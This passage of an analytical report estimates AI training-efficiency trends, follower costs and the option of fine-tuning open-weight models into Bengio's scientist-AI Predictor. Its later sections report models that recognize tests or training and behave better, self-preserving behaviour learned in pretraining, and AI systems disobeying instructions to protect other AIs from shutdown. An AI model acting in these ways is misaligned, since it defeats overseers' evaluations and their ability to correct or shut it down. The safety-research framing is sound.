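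However, anyone who trains a model today already uses a Transformer and follows the Chinchilla rule, so the estimated $1 million cost of that run reflects both savings. Only new improvements can make the same run cheaper next year, and they help a developer whose runs stay the same size somewhat less than one whose runs are growing.

Davidson gives another invented example to show how much less a developer gains if its training runs stay the same size. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had used the 2026 methods but kept the run at 10<sup>25</sup>, it might have produced a model that the 2025 methods could match with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a gain of 2.5-fold. The difference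 is modest over a single year because the large developer's runs have only tripled in size. It becomes huge only in comparisons like the LSTM one, which span a decade of growth.

There is one well-documented case at the small end. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training small language models, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, splits this 600-fold fall over seven years into rough guesses:

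| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for a 40-fold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year, well below even the estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Only the split is guesswork, and even if better methods and data had produced the whole 600-fold gain, the rate would be just 2.5-fold a year.

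Better data is the largest item in the table. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat is trained on a public collection of educational text selected with much more care. Small developers can download such a collection, but large companies also pay for expert-written data that they don't share.

Scale-dependence probably hurts small developers most when they look for their own improvements. An idea that would save a lot of compute in a large run may save none in a small test, or even make the model worse, so a developer who can afford only small tests will tend to discard it. Copying a method that a larger company has already shown to work at scale avoids this problem.

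### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in recent years that it was the main source of growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a single run. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under that limit, and outsiders had typically overestimated their compute.

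The Rosetta Stone figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 units of that would have happened with training compute held constant. By that measure, better methods and data accounted for slightly more than half of the growth up to late 2025. Kaplan's statement suggests their share has risen since.

The overestimates matter because every outside estimate of efficiency depends on an estimate of training compute. The forum user Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and lowered the guess in a reply to backslashN after the disclosure. If the true figure was 10<sup>26</sup>, those models were about three times as efficient as the original guess implied.

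The effect of this error on the yearly rate depends on the estimates for older models. If those were accurate and the threefold error developed over two years, the true rate is √3, or about 1.7, times the estimated rate, so a sixfold fall per year becomes about tenfold. If outsiders overestimated all models by the same factor, the rate doesn't change.

The correction has the opposite effect on catch-up efficiency, because a lower compute figure for the original model means a smaller fall in the compute needed to match it. Suppose a follower matches a Claude model a year later with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The compute needed has fallen 30-fold if the original took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but only tenfold if it took 10<sup>26</sup>. MIRI's analysis relied mostly on models with fairly reliable compute figures, which leaves out many closed models. If a closed model reached some level first, and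 with little compute, MIRI's line for that level may start too high and fall too steeply. The disclosure therefore narrows the gap between the sixfold and sixteenfold estimates, but nobody can say by how much until companies publish figures for individual models.

Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

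### Cheaper training, more expensive answers

Some of the measured fall in training compute comes from developers shifting compute from training to answering queries. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer.

This affects the sixfold estimate, because every model that advanced the frontier in the Rosetta Stone data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Spread over three years, a one-time tenfold gain would contribute about 2.2-fold a year. Dividing the sixfold estimate by that would leave a little under threefold a year, close to the older estimate. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that progress in training methods may not have sped up as much as the two headline figures imply.

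The cost of running a model of a given quality is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* accepts an estimate of about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper chips, and attributes most of it to distilling large models into small ones. This saving is separate from the fall in training compute and helps only developers who have a good large model to distill.

For scientist AI, the balance between training and inference compute depends on how often people use the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations for each token it reads or writes. A guardrail that used 1,000 tokens per check would take 45 billion checks to consume as much compute as its training run. At 10,000 tokens per check, the number would fall to 4.5 billion. A laboratory using the model as a scientific tool would never come close to either number, so it could use long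 reasoning to get better answers while adding little to the total compute. A guardrail that checks every action of a widely used agent could pass 4.5 billion checks within weeks, and from then on its owner would save more compute by shortening the reasoning than by training more efficiently.

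## Do efficiency gains make it cheaper to lead, or only to follow?

Efficiency gains make it much cheaper to match last year's best models, but not today's. The leading companies use the same gains on much larger training runs, so the cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising even as the cost of any fixed capability falls. A small developer can follow, but how far behind depends on its budget and on how much it can learn from the leaders.

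### What an older frontier costs

Suppose a frontier model takes *C* operations to train today, and that this number has been growing *g*-fold a year. The frontier model of *L* years ago then took *C*/*g*<sup>L</sup>. If methods have improved *a*-fold a year since then, a developer who uses today's methods needs *a*<sup>L</sup> times less than that:

compute needed = *C* / (*g* × *a*)<sup>L</sup>

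A reasonable value for *C* is 10<sup>26</sup>, the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the middle estimate for *a* is six. The value of *g* depends on which models count as the frontier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and GPT-5 (August 2025) at a speculative 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is growth of 1.6-fold a year. Ending the series with xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) instead gives 3.9-fold. But Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index despite using over seven times as much compute, so 1.6 is probably the better figure for the models that led. It also fits Anthropic's ceiling, since going from GPT-4's compute to 10<sup>26</sup> by late 2026 is growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

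The dollar figures below use DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation and cover only the final training run.

| Age of the frontier to match | *a* = 6, *g* = 1.6 | *a* = 6, *g* = 3.9 | *a* = 2, *g* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($52 million) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($33 million) | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($89 million) |
| 1 year | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($17 million) | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ($7 million) | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> ($50 million) |
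| 2 years | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> ($1.7 million) | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> ($0.3 million) | 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> ($16 million) |

All these figures are for a follower with today's best methods. A follower whose methods are as old as the model it wants to match gets no benefit from *a* and needs *C*/*g*<sup>L</sup>, which for a year-old frontier is about $100 million instead of $17 million. The figures could also be too low if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the ceiling, as Nesov suggested in a reply to backslashN. If they used three times the ceiling, every figure in the table would triple.

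The formula also gives the lag behind the frontier for a given budget. With *g* = 1.6, a $5 million final run buys a model about a year and a half behind the frontier if *a* = 6, and about three years behind if *a* = 2. If the budget stays the same, the lag at *a* = 6 grows by about two and a half months every year, because frontier runs keep getting bigger. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce the lag's growth to about a month a year.

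### Why the leaders gain as well

Better methods don't close the gap between two developers who both use them. If one trains with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the other with 10<sup>25</sup>, a method that doubles efficiency makes their runs equivalent to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with the old methods, and the ratio is still ten to one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) bases its analysis on the point that a developer with less compute needs gains the leader doesn't share in order to catch up. The essay puts the gap at about tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

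A leader also needs compute to serve its customers. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights gets around this problem, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

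### Could a small group find the best methods first?

A group with little compute could still take the lead if it found better methods and kept them to itself. A shortage of compute might even help it find them. DeepSeek devised the compressed attention memory it used in V3, and Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 on two of its own methods, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals (*Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). Epoch AI also grants that a leading company has more to lose from a risky design, because its failed runs cost so much more.

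Barnett's catalog of 36 pretraining innovations shows that many good ideas took little computation to develop. The experiments reported in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight chips, which would cost about $65 at V3's cost per operation. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, in many cases because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody has to train a whole model to check them. Some of these nine still need a large cluster for a short test. A research group limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations in the catalog.

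But the requirements are rising quickly. Among the innovations that did need substantial computing, Barnett found that the number of operations required grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing falls. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations by 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million and require a cluster of around 1,000 H100s. A small laboratory could pay for one such project, but probably not for a steady series of them and the attempts that fail. The catalog also omits much of the later work of showing that an idea still works in large models, and anything that closed companies discovered but never published.

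Some researchers assign compute a much larger role. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending only on compute for experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency in their model is proportional to the growth rate of that compute, so if the compute grows half as fast, efficiency does too. They test a different part of the model, the link between training compute and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and find that it holds up fairly well in two model families. But this is little evidence about whether ideas come from experiments or from researchers. They chose the compute-only assumption partly for simplicity, and they sketch a version that includes labor.

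Barnett's evidence is more direct, but it shows only that small groups *could* have made many of these discoveries. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. A small group with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods ten times as efficient just to match the leader, let alone overtake it. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, that is about 15 months of the whole industry's progress, which the group would have to make in secret. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning models, which OpenAI invented, may have been an advance of that size.

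### How far behind the followers are

In practice, developers with less compute have stayed fairly close to the leaders. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months. It also found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

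Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it did so and catch up. After OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to match it on the benchmarks of the time. In the agent era that followed, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each cycle takes about half as long as the one before. That trend rests on only three points, each measured on different benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that the next cycle will take two or three months.

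Kimi K3 seemed to fit the trend. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model had reset the AI race overnight. But a broader comparison, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index and found that American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier.

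That figure is backward-looking. scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate, predicting that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, about 8.6 months after its April 2026 announcement. The forward lag was longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump. Moonshot may have caught up sooner, in about seven months. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on November 4 and scored higher than Fable 5, which scaling01 considered about as capable as Mythos Preview, although the score comes from a different index.

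*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurements. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind the closed model that had first reached its score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point, and the average over time is higher. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

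The lag also depends on the skill. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, asked K3 to develop working attacks for 41 software vulnerabilities in a browser component. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. A guardrail that checks an agent's software patches would need this kind of knowledge, so the four-month average probably understates the lag for that job.

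The measured lag can also be longer on tests that developers haven't seen and so can't train for. CAISI, the American institute, included two sets of unpublished problems among nine benchmarks and found DeepSeek-V4 about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested three to six months. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on benchmarks they chose themselves, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

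All of these comparisons use public models, and companies have better ones in-house. Anthropic's loss curves include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable. Adding the same delay to K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would put it nearly seven months behind. The true gap is smaller if Moonshot also holds models back before release.

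### What followers depend on

Better methods alone don't explain how little compute followers have needed to catch up. In May 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, three months after Anthropic released it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress should have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about an eighth as much compute, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been inefficient for its time, or R1 may have made up for less training by reasoning longer. Followers also learn from the leaders in several ways, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how much each one helps.

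The first is copying methods, either from papers or by working them out from public hints. In 2021, a small team of academics knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Within seven months of its debut, they had built RoseTTAFold, which used perhaps half the training compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

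Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai also suggests that copying doesn't let followers skip most of the research. Leaders read the followers' papers too, and these are often more detailed than the leaders' own.

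Hiring also moves knowledge both to and from the leading companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, bringing knowledge that no paper contains. But the leading companies can pay more and often recruit from smaller rivals and universities, so hiring probably doesn't favor the followers overall.

Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps the developer with the weaker model. Strictly, it means training on the stronger model's full probabilities for each token, which outsiders usually can't see, but the word now also covers training on its answers. It takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which would cost less than $300 at V3's price.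 That excludes the cost of producing the examples and, more importantly, of pretraining Qwen2.5.

What the smaller models learned was uneven:

| Model | Competition math (AIME) | Math problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
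| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's ability on ordinary math problems but lost much of its ability in science. Judging by MATH alone, distillation seems to save a factor of a hundred or more, but the saving is far smaller for broad ability. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation saves several-fold while keeping a wide range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.

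A several-fold saving could account for much of the unexplained factor of five for R1, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it relied on other companies' models. Distillation also has drawbacks that average scores can hide. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts and at tasks unlike their training examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on coding benchmarks. A distilled model also still needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks, because it has to learn from its own mistakes.

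### What happens if the leaders share less

The leading companies already guard their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that even revealing a ceiling on Anthropic's training compute hurt the company competitively.

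The same formula gives an estimate of what this secrecy costs followers. A follower whose methods are half a year out of date needs √6, or about 2.4, times as much compute, so matching a year-old frontier costs about $41 million instead of $17 million. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish a great deal, and as long as they do, a small developer might never fall that far behind. But they may stop. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba already keeps its best models closed and that Meta has backed away from its earlier commitment to open weights.

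Blocking distillation could matter just as much. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which may have supplied about 100 billion tokens. If distillation saves a factor of three, a follower that lost access to it and couldn't raise its budget would fall about six months further behind. But enforcement is difficult, because competitors can collect a model's answers through the same access that customers use.

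A company can avoid that problem by not releasing the model. The public frontier then stands still, and followers appear to catch up even as the real gap grows. scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success, since the American companies were holding back stronger models amid legal uncertainty about releasing them. K3 came out a month after the US government had Fable and Mythos withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

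Developers can still use the models they withhold to speed up their own research. McCandlish expects AI progress to accelerate as AI systems do more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. In that case, leaders and followers would no longer have the same *a*. If the leaders' methods improved ninefold a year and everyone else's sixfold, the leaders' advantage would grow by half every year, on top of any difference in compute.

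Withholding models would make it easier for scientist AI to replace agents, since it would have to compete only with the agents that customers can buy. It would also make it harder for scientist AI to serve as a guardrail inside a leading company, where it would have to check the actions of models that outsiders have never seen and whose abilities they can't measure or copy.

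## How much does starting from an open-weight model save?

Fine-tuning a large open-weight base model might take a few hundred times less compute than pretraining it. It could cost less than training a small model from scratch, and the result would be more capable. But the developer gives up the mathematical safety guarantee and inherits whatever the network learned by imitating people.

In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train a model of under 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size, though Bengio doesn't expect a model that small to compete with commercial ones. Alternatively, LawZero could continue training a much larger model that another developer has pretrained, using the new objective. Bengio would probably start from a base model rather than one that has been through reinforcement learning.

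### What each route costs

The rule of thumb for training compute applies to both pretraining and fine-tuning, because both adjust the parameters in the same way. For a given network, the saving is the ratio of their token counts. The estimates below assume a base model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and use DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation.

| Training run | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Cost |
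|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $1.2 million |
| Large model from scratch | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $16 million |
| Large model, fine-tuned | 49 billion | 10 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $5,000 |
| Large model, fine-tuned | 49 billion | 100 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $47,000 |
| Large model, fine-tuned | 49 billion | 1 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $470,000 |

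(The small model costs slightly more than the $1 million estimated earlier because V3's chips ran at a lower share of their peak speed.)

Nobody knows how much fine-tuning scientist AI would need. DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason like R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, but those models were still predicting the next token, as before. A Predictor has to learn a new kind of output and a new distinction between claims and facts, so 100 billion tokens seems a more sensible guess. That much fine-tuning takes about 330 times less compute than pretraining the same network, and 25 times less than training the small model. Even fine-tuning on a trillion tokens would take less than half the compute of training the small model.

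For a team testing a new training objective, the number of attempts it can afford probably matters more than the price of each one. If the first version fails, the team can fix it and fine-tune again for $47,000, whereas a failed run from scratch wastes over a million dollars.

The formula leaves out memory. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters on each token, but all 671 billion have to be in the chips' memory. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its latest adjustment and some running averages. The total is about 10.7 terabytes, which requires at least 134 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A developer can avoid most of this by training only a small set of added parameters, but this also limits how far the model can change. Access to a cluster may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the cost. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia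 had donated computing for training and evaluating the core parts of scientist AI. Without that computing, even starting from an open-weight model might not be feasible.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety guarantee that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is:

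P(dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

Both numbers are defined in terms of loss bands, which are groups of possible networks whose answers are about equally far, overall, from the Bayesian posterior. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Training might favor dangerous networks over harmless ones in the same band, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which it can multiply their share. If at most one random network in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

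The proof takes only a few lines. At any point in training, the network is in exactly one band, so the total chance of danger is an average over the bands:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band)

Within each band, the chance of danger is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>. The average across bands can't exceed that limit either, which gives the bound. The difficult part is showing that C<sub>bad</sub> and R<sub>shell</sub> are small.

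For R<sub>shell</sub>, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot slowly damages 100 healthy users. To let this happen, the chatbot's guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since real mistakes need not be independent.

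The case for a small C<sub>bad</sub> rests on consequence-invariance, under which training would favor dangerous networks only by accident.

Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. A developer who gives up the guarantee therefore loses an argument for safety rather than a measured level of safety.

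### Why the bound needs a random start

Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. They explain that it must be trained only on contextualized data, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

The theorem also doesn't apply when training always starts from one downloaded model. It requires that training never reach a network that the random start could not have produced, and with only one possible starting network, the first adjustment violates this condition. The starting share of dangerous networks is then either 0 or 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety even if that share is 0.

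A developer could try to repair the argument by counting the original pretraining as the first part of training, so that the process begins with random parameters. But C<sub>bad</sub> would then have to cover everything the network learned by imitating people, which could keep its mistakes from being independent. A network that had picked up a tendency to protect other AI systems might misjudge all 10,000 chatbot messages for the same reason. If one pretrained network in a hundred had such a tendency and kept it through fine-tuning, the chance of danger would be 1%. In the chatbot example, C<sub>bad</sub> would then be 10<sup>19,998</sup>, and the bound would offer no protection.

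Another advantage of random networks is that developers can set them up so that their first answers are all close to 50%. A network misses a harm by giving it a low probability, so starting near 50% puts it far from the dangerous mistakes. A pretrained network starts with answers close to 0% or 100%, some of them wrong.

An appendix to the paper contains a weaker result that might still hold after fine-tuning. With enough compute, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and a guardrail based on the trained Predictor becomes safe if one based on the exact posterior would be. This argument doesn't depend on where training starts, but it applies only in the limit of very long training. Fine-tuning is cheap because it is short, so a developer who fine-tuned for as long as the original pretraining would save nothing.

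### Fine-tuning without the guarantee

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fine-tuned model would probably be fine anyway, depending on how much fine-tuning it gets. He wants LawZero's early systems to be useful even if they don't meet all the conditions of the proof, because nobody knows how much time there is to build better ones. The 2026 paper also says that fine-tuned models could provide evidence that the approach improves safety and accuracy.

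Bengio hopes for evidence that the model deceives less often as fine-tuning proceeds, while its capability holds steady. LawZero would measure this at several points during fine-tuning. A single long run would be enough, because the developer can save a copy of the model at each point and test the copies later. For a model the size of V4-Pro, a run of a trillion tokens would cost about $470,000, plus the cost of testing.

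How deception falls with more fine-tuning would also show how much money fine-tuning saves over training from scratch. If deception nearly disappears after 10 billion tokens, almost any research group can afford a strong honest model. If it levels off well above zero, fine-tuning may be unable to remove the rest, and training from scratch would look worth its price.

One problem with relying on such tests is that, according to Bengio himself, the most advanced models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Research by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, which LawZero lists on its *Research* page, suggests that models might also be able to recognize training. They took open-weight Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed their internal signals while the models read one sentence of a text. They did this either by switching off part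 of the signal, a technique called dropout that some developers use during training, or by adding random noise. The models could tell which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell dropout from noise.

This doesn't show that any model uses such clues to behave differently in training. But it does mean that a deception score could fall either because the model has become more honest or because it has become better at passing the test. The second explanation seems less likely for a base model, which hasn't been through training that rewards passing tests.

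Bengio and colleagues propose other checks that would be harder to pass by behaving well. Researchers can ask a model for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that someone made the claim, and see whether it distinguishes the two. They can also check whether its probability for a statement stays the same when they reword or translate it, and look for contradictions. A model that gives 80% to a statement and 60% to its negation is inconsistent even if it sounds honest, because the two should add up to 100%.

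### Predictors built from language models so far

LawZero doesn't seem to have published results from either route. Its *Research* page lists no trained Predictor, and according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that trained language models to estimate probabilities in other ways.

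Base models can already estimate, to some extent, how likely an answer is to be correct. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely in the base model, but much less well after post-training. This is a good reason to start from a base model, although choosing among four answers is much easier than judging any statement about the world.

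Fine-tuning can also turn a fairly small model into a good forecaster. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines from before each outcome. The model matched or beat OpenAI's much more expensive o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated.

Bengio objects to reinforcement learning, but the model couldn't improve its score by influencing the events in these questions, because they had already happened. In the interview, he accepted a similar method, in which a model learns to predict past events using only information from before they happened.

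The Explainer also has a precedent in amortized inference, in which researchers train a network to propose likely explanations directly instead of weighing every possible one. Edward Hu, Bengio and others applied this method to language models of up to about 6 billion parameters in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), which Bengio and colleagues cite in describing the Explainer. Their models learned to propose chains of reasoning in proportion to their probability, instead of settling on one, and adapted to new tasks from few examples.

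Together, these experiments make it plausible that fine-tuning can produce a working Predictor at modest cost. But they tested the models on questions with known answers. Scientist AI is supposed to judge claims that nobody can check, such as what a person intended, and the developer has to hope that behavior learned on checkable questions carries over to those claims.

### Habits that come with the weights

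A downloaded model has already been trained on people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reviews evidence that language models repeat common falsehoods, as one would expect from a training objective that doesn't favor truth. When sources conflict, models can be swayed by how formal and polished a text looks. If a developer fine-tuned V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens of contextualized text, that text would have to outweigh the rest of the training data despite being only 0.3% of the total.

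The more worrying habits are those that resemble goals. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, called it plausible that some self-preserving behavior comes from pretraining. In the later interview, he pointed to AI systems that disobey instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. This earns them no obvious reward, but protecting others like oneself is very human. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training models on text about undesirable behavior makes them more likely to behave that way. Contextualization is supposed to prevent this, but a base model has already been trained on such text in its original form.

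Wiblin was more worried about the later training that turns models into agents. If that training is the main source of unwanted goals, starting from a base model avoids most of the problem and fine-tuning looks much safer. But it helps only partly if Bengio is right that pretraining also matters a great deal.

The line between the two kinds of training is also becoming less clear. Z.ai, for example, included synthetic records of agents at work in a late stage of GLM-4.5's training, before it made the base model into an assistant. An ordinary base model learns to continue such records, and so to act as the agent. The records aren't harmful in themselves, and Bengio would use them to teach the Predictor what happens when an agent takes a certain action.

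### Finding a suitable model

Not every open-weight developer publishes its base model. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models, so a developer who starts from them has to train away the assistant behaviour as well as the tendency to imitate human text. Licences can also restrict how a model is used. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta requires anyone who distributes a model built on its recent Llama models to start the model's name with "Llama". That would be a minor nuisance for a research group, but stricter terms could matter if LawZero wanted to sell a product.

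Missing information about the training data causes more trouble. Bengio noted in his 2025 talk that open-weight developers typically share a model's parameters and the code for running it, but not the training data or training code. Without the data, a researcher testing the model's forecasts of past events can't be sure that it wasn't trained on the outcomes. The planned comparison between a small scientist AI and an open-weight model of the same size also requires the data, because Bengio wants both models trained on the same data. If the data are secret, LawZero would have to train the ordinary model as well, which would double the cost to about $2.3 million.

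The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI avoid this problem, because the institute publishes their training data. It also publishes copies of the models saved at various points in pretraining. LawZero could fine-tune several of these copies to see whether models that have imitated people for longer are harder to make honest. This would directly test Bengio's worry about pretraining. But Olmo models are much smaller than the best open-weight models, so they would make a less capable Predictor.

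Another option is to work with a company that has its own models. According to The Logic, LawZero hopes to partner with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build its method into their existing models. A partner could supply an unreleased base model and say what went into it.

Even with the right model, capability is hard to measure. Bengio said that LawZero's experiments had already shown that a little fine-tuning on anything lowers most open-weight models' benchmark scores. He suspects that the developers trained the models too closely to the benchmarks, in which case the lost points never represented real ability. But fine-tuning can also make a network forget useful things, and a lower score alone doesn't show which happened.

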